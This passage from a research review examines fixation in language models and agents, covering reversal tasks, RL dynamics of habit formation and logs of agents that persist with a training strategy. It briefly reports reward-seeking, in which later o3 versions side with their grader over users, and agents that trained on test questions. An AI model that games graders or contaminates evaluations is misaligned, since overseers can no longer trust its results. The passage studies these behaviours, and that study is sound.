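| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61% | 52% |

GPT-5.5's rise in Φ overstates its improvement, because the prompt included an instruction to stop making the extra calls that had lowered its score. The fall in missed groups from 18% to zero is better evidence that it adapted more reliably. DeepSeek improved on both measures. Unlike Luchins's "Don't be blind", this prompt supplied the whole strategy, so the results show only that these two models could follow it and leave open whether they would have found it themselves.

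The prompt helped Gemini only a little and did not help MiMo. Ye suggests that more capable models respond better, which fits the four results but needs testing on a larger sample. Ye also tested Claude Opus 4.8 in six runs without the prompt, and it completed 99% of turns after the change to C.

### Rule changes in games

Interactive games make adaptation harder because the player has to work out new rules as well as abandon old ones. In *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments*, Sawyer, Ke and colleagues (2024) used a text version of Alchemy, a game in which players learn which potions make stones more valuable. After ten rounds, the researchers changed the potions' effects without notice and continued the game for ten more.

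Gemini 2.5's and Claude 3.7's scores dropped after the change, then returned to their earlier levels. The prompt gave both models some general information about the game, and they had to summarise what they had learned after each round. Without either aid, both models' scores collapsed after the change and did not recover. Sawyer and colleagues removed both aids together in this test, so it does not show which one mattered. A summary could help by making the model compare its expectations with recent results, or just by making a long record easier to use.

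With the same help, ChatGPT-4o learned the original rules well, but after the rules changed it did no better than trying potions at random. Each condition had only ten games, and all these models are now old.

Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *AdaExploreBench*. An agent had to choose one of four actions in fields such as finance and healthcare. The best choice depended on a hidden rule that combined several factors, which the agent could investigate by running its own trial cases. Partway through, the researchers replaced one factor and reversed the effect of another. In a control condition, they left the rule unchanged. Random choices score 0 and the best possible choices score 100.

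Removing the change raised the average score of the eight models by 6.2 points. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained the most, 14.7 points, and GPT-6 Sol gained almost nothing. The weakest models gained less than a point, probably because they had not learned the original rule well enough to lose much when it changed. A small loss after a change can therefore mean either that a model is flexible or that it never learned the original rule. GPT-6 Sol's score of 61.9 with the change suggests that it is flexible.

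The researchers also asked the agents which factors mattered before and after the change, and scored how well the differences between their answers matched the actual change. Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 63.7%, GPT-6 Sol 47.6% and GPT-6 Luna 10.0%. Even the better agents often described the change incompletely. This is only a loose test of habit, because the researchers removed the agents' earlier decisions from the context but left their trial cases, so an agent could go wrong by trusting old evidence but not by copying its past decisions.

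The grid game in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) is less useful here because its log announced changes in the environment, and because it also had noisy observations, hidden rules and unreliable movement. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded in at most half of their games when conditions changed during play.

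### Why the results disagree

The reliability of the feedback probably explains part of the contrast between card sorting and the planet game, but it can't explain all of it. *Reflection-Bench* (2024) also used rewards with an element of chance, and most of its models followed a win-stay, lose-shift pattern, while the five that scored below 50 points stuck with the old choice after the reversal. In another task the rewards swapped every two trials, and none of the models recognised the pattern over 20 reversals, including those that had responded to losses in the first task.

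The answer format may also matter. The models in the planet game had to reply with one letter, so they could not reason in writing about whether a loss was bad luck. Ye's agents could reason in writing, but sometimes they still cycled through failed tools. Written reasoning is useful only if the model considers that its method may have stopped working.

Differences between models are harder to separate from differences between tasks. DeepSeek models look relatively inflexible in several of these studies: V3.2 rarely left a losing planet, V4-Pro often returned to a failed tool group, and V4.1-Flash lost the most when a hidden rule changed. But each of these results comes from a different model on a different task, and DeepSeek-R1 was the only model in the card-sorting comparison whose errors were not mainly perseverative.

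Training a model to predict human choices does not guarantee that it will change its own choices as people do. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a model trained on human choices, in a task with a single reversal after 50 trials. Centaur shifted only weakly away from the old option, and in some runs not at all, although its training data included a task with several reversals. In the same evaluation, a simple model based on repeating choices predicted behaviour in the reversal task reasonably well. Because players usually repeat their last choice, a model can predict most choices correctly while missing the few trials on which they switch.

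## Changing the reward while training continues

The models in the reversal and tool experiments had fixed weights, so they could adapt only through their context. If training continues after the reward changes, the weights can change too, and training can in principle remove a habit it created earlier. How quickly this happens depends heavily on how often the model still tries other methods.

### The push towards a second method

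A *policy* is the rule by which a model chooses what to do. Suppose a policy uses the direct method with probability p and the practised method with probability 1 − p. Training adjusts the log-odds, z = log(p/(1 − p)), which are 0 when p is 0.5 and about −6.9 when p is 0.001. If the direct method earns a reward r_D and the practised method earns r_P, the expected reward is

J = p·r_D + (1 − p)·r_P.

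A small increase in z raises p by p(1 − p) times that increase. The slope of the expected reward is therefore

dJ/dz = p(1 − p)(r_D − r_P).

Training moves z in proportion to this slope, towards the direct method if the slope is positive and towards the practised method if it is negative.

On a critical problem scored only for correctness, both methods score 1, so the push is zero whatever the value of p. A policy that uses the long, practised method 99.9% of the time therefore gets no push to change, however many critical problems it is trained on. On an extinction problem, the direct method scores 1 and the practised method scores 0, so the push is p(1 − p).

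| Probability of direct method | Push on an extinction problem | Chance that eight attempts include the direct method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 7.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.090 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 99.6% |

The slope at p = 0.001 is about 250 times smaller than at p = 0.5. With a step size of 1 and exact slopes, a policy starting at p = 0.001 needs about 1,000 updates to reach 0.5, while one starting at 0.1 needs about 13.

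By the same calculation, practice problems take about 1,000 updates to lower p from 0.5 to 0.001, so in this idealised case the habit takes as long to lose as to form. But real training estimates the slope from samples. In the simplest method, which reinforces each successful attempt, practice produces many small updates because nearly every attempt succeeds. After the reward changes, successes are rare at first, but each produces a large update. At p = 0.001, the first success takes 1,000 attempts on average.

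The zero push on critical problems also assumes that the model carries out both methods perfectly. If it gets 99% of its practised solutions right but only 90% of its direct ones, the reward difference is −0.09, and training on critical problems strengthens the habit.

The two-method policy also simplifies by using the same p for every problem. If its training mixes practice and extinction problems, it moves towards the direct method only when the extinction problems outnumber the practice ones. A real model can learn to distinguish the two kinds of problem, using the direct method where it must and keeping the long one for critical problems. A model that solves extinction problems during training may therefore still use the long method on recovery problems.

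### Charging for each step

A small penalty per step makes training favour the direct method even when both methods are correct. Suppose the practised method takes four steps, counting the first filling of a jar, and the direct method takes two. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, their rewards on a critical problem are 0.96 and 0.98. The push is always towards the direct method, but at 0.02 × p(1 − p) it is 50 times weaker than on an extinction problem. Starting from p = 0.001, the switch would take about 50,000 updates instead of 1,000.

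A larger penalty speeds this up, but above 0.25 per step a correct four-step solution gets less reward than giving up immediately. The penalty can also be too small to make up for the direct method's lower accuracy. In the example with 99% and 90% accuracy, it favours the direct method only above 0.045 per step.

Developers already use penalties of this kind. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company subtracted penalties for the length of the final answer and for reasoning effort while training its model on open-ended conversations. It did so because the reward model tended to give higher scores to longer responses.

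### Comparing answers within a group

Many developers train reasoning models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same problem. In its usual form, each answer's reward r becomes an *advantage*:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose one of eight answers to an extinction problem uses the direct method. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the direct answer has an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.38.

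Now suppose the group is sampled on a critical problem, with the penalty of 0.01 per step. The difference between the rewards and their standard deviation are both 50 times smaller, so the advantages are the same. A slightly shorter solution is therefore reinforced as strongly as the only correct solution in a group. Versions of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation don't have this effect.

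Ordinary mistakes can cancel most of the benefit. If one of the seven practised answers contains an arithmetic error, the standard deviation mostly reflects that error. The direct answer then has an advantage of 0.43 and each correct practised answer has 0.37, so training reinforces them almost equally.

If all eight answers use the practised method and earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. At p = 0.001 this happens more than 99% of the time. Averaged over many groups of eight, the push on extinction problems is still about 175 times weaker at p = 0.001 than at p = 0.5, because normalising can amplify a rare success only when the group contains one.

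A habit might survive a change of reward for three reasons, each of which calls for a different remedy. The model may never try the better method, the network may have lost its ability to learn, or the model may have learned a rule that agreed with the reward only in the original training conditions.

### When the better method never appears

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, ran a small simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. They used GRPO to reward the quality of the actions, and gave some actions a trait that earned no reward itself. The trait became more common when good actions tended to have it and less common when bad actions did. In the limiting case, where no action had the trait, its frequency could not change, however useful the trait might have been.

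In a language model, almost any answer has some probability, but reinforcement learning can make unusual answers too rare to matter. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training using *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models often did better with many. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter model's pass@128 was about 9 percentage points higher before the training than after it.

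A lucky guess can raise pass@k, but Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for some of the hardest problems and found valid solutions to most of them. The result suggests that training made some useful lines of reasoning rarer. It does not establish fixation, because pass@k depends only on whether answers are correct, and a model could lose variety without settling on one method.

Researchers usually measure this variety as entropy,

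H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of each option. For the two-method policy, H is 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.008 at p = 0.001. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Cui, Zhang and colleagues found that performance R and the entropy of a model's choice of words followed

R = −a·e^H + b

when they took no steps to preserve entropy, with a and b depending on the model and data. Performance improved as entropy fell, up to a ceiling of b − a at zero entropy. The gains thus came from using up variety that the model might need later if the reward changed.

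That loss may be avoidable. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, with measures to preserve entropy. The trained model solved some problems that the original failed on every attempt. All these models are small or old by late 2026, so the figures are a poor guide to how much variety the best current models lose.

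The state of the model before reinforcement learning also matters. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explores "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which an early advantage can grow. Reflection rewrote the example conversations that its model imitated before reinforcement learning, making them more concise and less formulaic. The model's score at the start of reinforcement learning did not change, but it rose much faster under the same training recipe. Greater variety in the starting model might explain the faster rise, but so might the shorter examples.

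If the better method is missing from the samples, a higher reward for it will have no effect. Adding a few demonstrations before reinforcement learning resumes would help, since they make the model more likely to sample the method. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* applies the same argument to the motives a model expresses in its reasoning: a reward can only act on motives that appear during training.

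### When the network can no longer learn

A network may encounter the better method often and still fail to learn it. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) identified one form of this problem, primacy bias, which is a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning. In one experiment, they trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, but first made its network perform 100,000 updates on its first 100 steps of experience. The robot then trained normally, but it kept performing much worse than a robot trained without the extra updates.

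They also tested whether a network learned badly because it had collected poor experience. A network that made nine updates per step learned badly, but a new network given the first network's stored experience learned well. The data therefore contained the information needed to run, but the old network had been unable to use it. Nikishin and colleagues found that periodically resetting part or all of a network, while keeping its stored experience, often improved results.

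In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) measured the decline in a network's *plasticity*, its ability to keep learning. They trained a network to distinguish two kinds of object in photographs, then trained it on a new pair, and so on for thousands of tasks. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as that of a network with no hidden layers. Because each task came with correct labels, a failure to try the right answer cannot explain this. Restarting a few little-used units during training largely prevented the decline.

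More recent work on language models does not show the same problem, at least in short training runs. In *Beyond Forgetting*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 and 7 billion parameters on five sequences of reasoning tasks, using 500 updates per sequence. They rewarded only correct answers and trained on each task in turn. Later training lowered scores on earlier tasks by an average of only 2.47 percentage points. But the final scores averaged 88% of what the same models scored when trained on all the tasks together.

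The table compares several remedies. The middle columns give percentage-point contributions to the final score, relative to ordinary training on one task after another.

| Training method | Learning the current task | Later training's effect on earlier tasks | Final score relative to joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task after another | 0 | 0 | 88% |
| Resetting inactive units | −7.8 | +3.0 | 78% |
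| Reinitialising weights (FIRE) | −4.0 | −14.5 | 29% |
| Penalty for departing from the previous policy | −5.0 | +5.4 | 95% |
| Replaying earlier prompts | +4.9 | −0.9 | 103% |

Resetting the inactive units made the models worse at the current task. If those units had been holding the models back, resetting them should have helped. This is evidence against plasticity loss as the main problem here, but it provides little evidence about a model that goes through thousands of tasks, as the network in the photograph experiment did.

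The penalty for departing from the previous policy is more directly connected with fixation. It protected earlier skills but made the current task harder to learn, as expected of a rule that discourages change. Developers often add such a penalty to keep a model stable during reinforcement learning. In the two-method example, it would keep p near its old value even after the reward began to favour the direct method.

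Replaying old prompts worked best, but only when the current model wrote new answers to them. On a sequence of ten text tasks, this raised the final score from 49.9% to 63.3%, close to the 65.3% from joint training. Reusing answers from an earlier version of the model lowered the score to 47.5%. Old answers may preserve old methods, and they also cause technical difficulties because the current model would not necessarily produce them.

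One of the ten tasks was a puzzle about measuring water with jugs. The model improved at it before being trained on it, and again while training on later tasks. In the transcripts Luo and colleagues chose as an illustration, the model at first found the best solution but repeatedly expressed doubt about it and gave no answer. By the end of the sequence, it reached that solution with shorter reasoning. Further training on other problems can evidently make a model more direct, but one puzzle isn't enough to establish how often this happens.

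Luo and colleagues explain the effect by comparing gradients, the directions in which different tasks push the weights. A small update that improves task k changes the expected reward on task i by approximately

η⟨gᵢ, gₖ⟩,

where gᵢ and gₖ are the two gradients, η is the step size, and the brackets stand for the inner product, which is positive when the gradients point in broadly the same direction. In their sequence of ten tasks, 82% of the pairs had a positive value. The same calculation could show whether learning from extinction problems will carry over to critical ones.

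### When the model learned a different rule

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a model remains capable in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the reward only in training. In the best-known example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun. The agent earned its reward by reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It could still avoid obstacles and enemies, but it had learned to head for the end of the level. Moving the coin in as few as 2% of the training levels made the agent noticeably more likely to collect it in the test.

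The coin in CoinRun carried the same reward throughout. Moving it revealed that the agent had been following a rule other than seeking the coin.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer produced a similar failure in a language model with half a billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, such as (36 + 22) × 6, after seeing a hint that another person had suggested one of the answers. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. In different training runs, the hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. Each run had 100 updates, each with 16 new questions and eight answers to each question.

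The researchers then tested the models on 512 questions with wrong hints. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint, and so got almost every question wrong. Following hints had made sense during training, because a small model may find arithmetic difficult and guessing among four options is right only 25% of the time.

The models were tested after training had ended, so the results do not show how quickly they would have recovered with further training on wrong hints. The two-method calculation suggests that recovery could start slowly, because a model that follows nearly every hint rarely produces the independent answers that the new reward would reinforce.

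Reflection had to correct a rule of this kind in its model. Some training tasks required an agent to ask a simulated user for missing information, and the model then began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. The company added a penalty for needless content, including such questions, and another for withholding an answer, for example by asking for clarification instead of giving one. The penalties reduced the behaviour. Changing the reward may have been enough because the model still answered directly some of the time, but Reflection does not report how often it did.

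### Forecasting which habits spread

Soubki and colleagues derive a general equation for these changes. Let s be 1 for an answer that has a certain trait, such as using the direct method, and 0 for one that does not. Let ω be an answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Then

change in the trait's frequency = Cov(ω, s),

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the answers that become more likely tend to have the trait. If an update raises the direct method from 10% to 12%, ω is 1.2 for direct solutions and about 0.98 for practised ones, and the covariance is 0.02. Biologists know the general form as the Price equation, which describes how selection changes the average trait in a population.

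The equation holds for any update, so its agreement with the total change does not explain why a trait spread. It is useful for tracking traits that are not part of the reward. In the experiment with hints, the equation's estimates closely matched the measured growth in hint-following.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, proposes a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. For a water-jar habit, the framework might separate the effect of rewarding correct answers from the effect of penalising steps. One of its predictions is that, with the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments.

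*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model of *reward-seeking*, in which a model reasons about what will earn reward instead of just doing the task. A strategy that works in every environment can be reinforced throughout training, while a habit that works in only one is reinforced only there. Reward-seeking could therefore start out less likely than the narrower habits and still overtake them if the training was diverse enough. This suggests that varied training could help a model abandon a narrow method like B − A − 2C but also encourage a broader habit that is harder to notice.

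Evidence from real models is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking* (Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) tested versions of o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run. Each version was taught that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers another, and later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models were trained differently, so the negative result does not refute the finding for o3, but it suggests that reinforcement learning can reward correct answers without making a model side more with its grader.

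## Records of agents that keep their first strategy

AI agents can now train models themselves, and their logs show what they do when a method stops improving results during hours of work. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, studied 1,338 of these logs, or trajectories, from the benchmark PostTrainBench. Each agent had ten hours on one graphics processor to train a small *base model*, which has learned only to continue text, to score highly on one of seven tests in subjects such as mathematics, programming and health. The agent chose the training method, found or made the data, wrote the code and submitted a trained model.

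### Changes of strategy and changes of settings

Lim and colleagues defined a strategy by its training algorithm, its source of data and its sequence of training stages. The main algorithms were *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers; a form of SFT that trains only a small add-on to the model; and reinforcement learning. Moving from SFT to reinforcement learning was a change of strategy, while a new learning rate, reformatted data or a repaired script was only a change of settings. A training run counted only if it started to update the weights, so writing a script for a new method was not enough.

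Of the 1,338 trajectories, 900 reached training. The agents changed strategy 74 times across 3,557 pairs of successive training runs, or 2.1%. They changed the algorithm 35 times, the data source 38 times and the stages once. All the algorithm changes came from 16 trajectories.

The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because Lim and colleagues could identify the data source in only 1,401 of the pairs. They counted the others as unchanged unless the algorithm or stages differed. The data source changed in 38 of the 1,401 pairs (2.7%). If it changed at the same rate in the remaining pairs, the overall rate would still be below 4%.

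| Agent | Most common first strategy | Strategy changes, all tests | Strategy changes, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Full SFT (71.9%) | 54 of 1,203 (4.5%) | 14 of 132 (10.6%) |
| Codex CLI | Add-on SFT (89.5%) | 15 of 943 (1.6%) | 3 of 120 (2.5%) |
| OpenCode | Full SFT (66.4%) | 5 of 1,411 (0.4%) | 1 of 196 (0.5%) |

The first strategy depended on the agent more than on the task. For every combination of test and base model, Claude Code chose full SFT more often than Codex CLI, and Codex CLI chose the add-on version more often. These preferences resemble the defaults from training that altered riddles reveal, but they could come from either the agents' models or their software, since both differed. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) similarly reports that coding agents' habits, such as reading the code before editing it, stayed much the same regardless of the task's difficulty.

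Claude Code responded somewhat to failure. It never changed strategy on a tool-use test where it averaged 86%, but it changed in 10.6% of pairs on AIME 2025, where it averaged about 5%. The other two agents scored even lower on AIME and hardly ever changed strategy.

### More experience and more computation

Lim and colleagues then tried to find out what would make an agent change its strategy. They used Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and one base model, and ran each condition three times on each of three tests: GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (short programming problems) and AIME 2025.

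To give the agent more experience, the researchers added a journal of its experiments, a library of advice on training, and a second agent that evaluated its results and made suggestions. Average scores rose from 64.7% to 77.3% on GSM8K and from 32.0% to 62.8% on HumanEval. In one representative run per test, the agent adopted all 22 of the evaluator's suggestions about details and none of its 21 suggestions about strategy.

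Those 21 refusals were not independent, because a suggestion counted again each time the evaluator repeated it. Eleven came from the HumanEval run, where the evaluator kept recommending reinforcement learning and once wrote "ABANDON FURTHER SFT". The agent wrote scripts for reinforcement learning but never ran them, and trained 14 variants with SFT instead. In the AIME run, the agent was already using reinforcement learning and ignored three suggestions to add some SFT first. Across the two runs, the agent therefore seems to have kept whichever strategy it was already using rather than favouring SFT.

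The evaluator and the agent it advised were both Opus 4.6. The model could recommend a new strategy when reviewing the work but did not adopt one when doing it, so ignorance of the alternatives is an unlikely explanation for why the agent kept its first strategy.

The evidence on computation comes from tracking the agent's scores as it used more tokens, not from a separate experiment. On GSM8K, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the last 11 million or so tokens added only 2.1 points. On AIME, with about 14 million more tokens, the agent solved one more problem out of 30, which could be chance. The agent used the extra computation to refine the same plan. But diminishing returns are common with any method, so they do not prove that a better strategy was available.

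### An instruction to switch

In another set of AIME runs, a human reviewed the agent's plan before training. In a representative run, the agent proposed SFT, and the reviewer told it to use SFT only as a brief warm-up before switching to reinforcement learning. The agent found that the base model could already produce the required answer format, so it skipped the warm-up. But it then kept to reinforcement learning just as firmly. Its best score came early, and it later repeated attempts that it had recorded as failures in its journal.

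Lim and colleagues also tested instructions given partway through a run. For each test, they returned to a saved point in one completed run and told the agent to switch to a named strategy in the time remaining. In a separate branch from the same point, they asked it to reconsider its strategy without naming an alternative.

| Test | Agent's own continuation | Asked to reconsider | Told to switch | Average of three other runs without instructions |
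|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 47.8% | 48.0% | 65.2% | 77.3% |
| HumanEval | 52.0% | 31.7% | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 | about 1.7 of 30 |

The last column shows ordinary runs with the same journal, library and evaluator. Its AIME figure follows from the published average across the three tests.

Instructing the agent to switch produced better results on every test than letting it continue on its own, by up to 17.44 percentage points. The agent could evidently carry out the alternative, so inability does not explain why it had kept to SFT.

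The gains are less impressive when compared with the last column. The GSM8K run was doing badly for this set-up, and even after the switch it finished below the usual score. On HumanEval, the switch only brought the run up to average. The instruction may therefore have improved poor runs without raising the agent above the level it often reaches unaided. Lim and colleagues also chose the branch points and new strategies after the runs had finished, so they had information that the agent lacked.

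The request to reconsider resembles Luchins's "Don't be blind", but it was less effective, and the agent kept SFT in all three cases. On AIME, the agent switched to the add-on version of SFT, which counts as a different algorithm under the study's definition, but only because an earlier job was still using the processors.

Lim and colleagues conclude that the agent lacks "the decision to reopen a committed strategy". The evaluator also suggested alternatives, but the agent ignored them, which complicates this conclusion. The human's message may have worked because it was an order rather than advice.

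### The limits of the records

The trajectories show that agents persist with a strategy in long, realistic work, where a poor choice can waste most of a ten-hour budget. We can't tell from them how much of this persistence is fixation, because the agents had no practice phase and no fresh agent took over halfway through a run. A fresh agent would have shown what an agent does with the same results when it hasn't done the earlier work itself.

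Nobody knows the best strategy for each task, so keeping the first one may often have been reasonable. Lim and colleagues describe five cases where an agent changed its algorithm unprompted. The score rose in four cases and fell in the fifth. In one of the four, the win rate rose from about 8% to 16.7%. The controlled results are also sensitive to chance, because there were three runs per condition and only one run per test for the mid-run instructions. They provide little evidence about the best current models, because the researchers excluded several agents with models newer than Opus 4.6. Those agents' results varied widely between runs, or the agents contaminated the data, for example by training on test questions.

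*Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026), a study of machine-learning competitions, gives another reason not to count every kept strategy as a mistake. The study covers 92 attempts in which an agent tried something unusual and scored badly. In 87% of these cases, the agent then refined the approach instead of abandoning it. But across all attempts, trying something more novel than last time had almost no relation to whether the score improved. Human competitors also settled into refining their solutions, though more slowly than the agents.

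### Search agents that usually switch

Shorter tasks can include the missing comparison. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave agents questions about fictional worlds, each described in 19 to 29 short documents. One chain of documents led to the answer and another to a dead end. Each agent started with a history of ten steps along the dead end, a history of ten steps of similar length through irrelevant documents, or no history. It then had 12 chances to search or open a document. Xiao and Yu counted a switch if at least one search returned mostly documents from the chain that led to the answer.

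With no history, all nine models switched every time. Eight of them also did so after the irrelevant steps, so a long history alone did not stop them from switching. Compared with the irrelevant steps, the dead-end steps lowered the switching rate of seven models by only 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points. After the dead-end steps, Opus 5 still switched 85% of the time and MiniMax M2.5 switched every time. Qwen3-Next's rate fell much further, from 87% to 23.5%.

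These results contradict any general claim that agents stay with their first approach. In an exploratory version, where the researchers rigged the first five searches so that the agent followed the dead end itself, Opus 5 again switched in 85% of runs. Haiku 4.5 switched in only 19%, but most of its runs ended before it reached a search that was not rigged. It switched in 49% of the runs that did reach one.

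However, switching methods is much easier in the search task than in PostTrainBench. A single search counts as a switch, while a new training algorithm may take hours to set up and run. The dead end had also never produced a correct answer, so the experiment measures the effect of earlier unsuccessful work rather than of practising a successful method.

Experience from other tasks is closer to a practice phase. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, found that this experience raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score on long research tasks by 0.093 on a 0-to-1 scale but lowered Gemini-3.1-Pro's by 0.017. Experience from earlier in the same task usually improved an agent's next solution, but sometimes kept the agent near a mediocre one.

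### How the set-up affects persistence

How developers organise an agent's work can also affect how likely it is to change strategy. *TrainExplorer* (2026) describes a system that lists possible strategies from more than 300 research papers before it starts training. Separate agents then propose changes, carry them out and assess the results. On PostTrainBench, the system had a strategy switch rate of 37.5%, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code using the same model, GLM-5.2. It also scored higher overall, at 39.0 against 31.7. In a test on one base model, removing the planning stage lowered the score from 37.8 to 32.5, so the list of alternatives seems to have helped.

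*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) follows one agent through about 100 experiments on the design of an image-recognition model. The agent had to keep a change if it beat the current best result and undo it otherwise. This rule favours small improvements over bold ideas that need several steps to improve the result. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of the agent's caution to the rule, and the rest to its reaction when bold changes failed and its reliance on familiar papers. They could not measure how much each factor contributed because they had only one run and did not test another rule.

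Some of the persistence may come from the conversation history. Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, found that separate runs of the same research agent tended to settle on different families of solutions and level off at different scores. Clearing the agent's conversation at intervals while keeping its files raised the average score across 11 tasks from 0.45 to 0.55, on a scale adjusted to run from 0 to 1. Starting several copies from the same point and keeping the best raised it to 0.57, and doing both raised it to 0.71. Clearing the conversation could have helped simply by shortening the context, so the higher score is only indirect evidence that it broke a habit.

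Removing the history can also do harm. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested agents built on small language models and found that 31% of failed actions exactly repeated an earlier failed action from the same run. Telling the model not to repeat itself did not help, and deleting the failed action from its context was the worst option. Deletion removed the evidence that the action had failed, whereas Cai's agents still had their files after a reset. Preventing the model from producing the same text again cut exact repeats from 31% to 8%, though a model can reword a failed command without changing its approach.

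## Where the human explanation fits models and where it fails

Models can behave like Luchins's participants for different reasons. The usual explanation of fixation in people treats it as a habit and rests on four premises:

1. Repetition strengthens one method in the solver.
2. Reusing that method saves effort.
3. The familiar method draws attention away from others.
4. A warning or a failure can break the habit.

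Each premise could be true of a model without the others.

### Practice that leaves no trace

Practice changes the person who does it. Huang and colleagues describe the mental set that comes from short-term practice as a temporary by-product of procedural learning, the process by which people acquire skills through repetition. Even so, an experimenter can't remove five water-jar problems from someone's memory.

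When a model's weights are fixed, practice changes only its context. Let w stand for the weights and c for the instructions and the test problem. The probabilities of the possible replies are then

before practice: P(reply | w, c)

after practice: P(reply | w, c, practice)

after deleting the practice: P(reply | w, c).

The first and last expressions are identical, so deleting the practice restores the earlier model exactly, provided the experimenter also deletes what the practice led to, such as saved notes and the model's own later repetitions. If a developer later trains the model on records of the conversation, the practice can affect the weights too.

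Repetition can still matter within a conversation, since five similar answers suggest a pattern more strongly than one does. But the model recalculates the influence of those answers for each token it writes, rather than building up a habit internally.

### How a transformer copies a pattern

Most current language models are transformers, which process text in a series of layers. In each layer, components called *attention heads* carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a component called an MLP transforms the information at each token separately.

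Elhage and colleagues introduced the idea of *induction heads*, which continue a repeated pattern, in 2021. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) illustrates them with the sequence A B C A B, where the natural next token is C. The copying takes two steps:

1. A head in an earlier layer adds information to C showing that the token before it was B.
2. At the second B, the induction head matches B to that information and makes C more likely as the next token.

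*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that ordinary attention heads become induction heads during standard training. Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that induction heads appear abruptly early in training. Removing them eliminated most of the models' ability to learn from context, according to *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025).

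Suppose every practice answer in the water-jar task includes the formula "B − A − 2C". Once the model has written "B −", an induction head can make "A" the likely continuation. If the answers contain only numbers, the text mostly doesn't repeat between problems, because 127 − 21 in one problem corresponds to 49 − 23 in another. The model then has to copy the relation between the jars, which takes more than a simple induction head.

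Later research suggests that these heads play a less exclusive role. Bansal and colleagues found in 2023 that copying ability fell almost steadily as they removed heads, suggesting that many heads contribute. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) cites work by Crosbie and Shutova in which removing a small fraction of the strongest induction heads reduced the benefit of worked examples by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks. The paper also describes heads that suppress copying, so transformers learn to avoid some repetition as well as to produce it.

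*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports a similar test on eight small open models. Removing the single strongest induction head reduced copying by a statistically significant amount in three of them, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 models. Removing the MLP from the same layer reduced copying by a comparable or greater amount. In Pythia-70M, for example, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head. The models were tiny by current standards, so the results don't show how much copying depends on each component in the best models.

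*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with 1.7 billion parameters and a separate component for copying. They copied repeated random sequences better than ordinary models, but in one test they had only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models. Training seems to favour copying because it helps predict text, and different parts of a network can do the copying.

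### What a model saves by reusing a method

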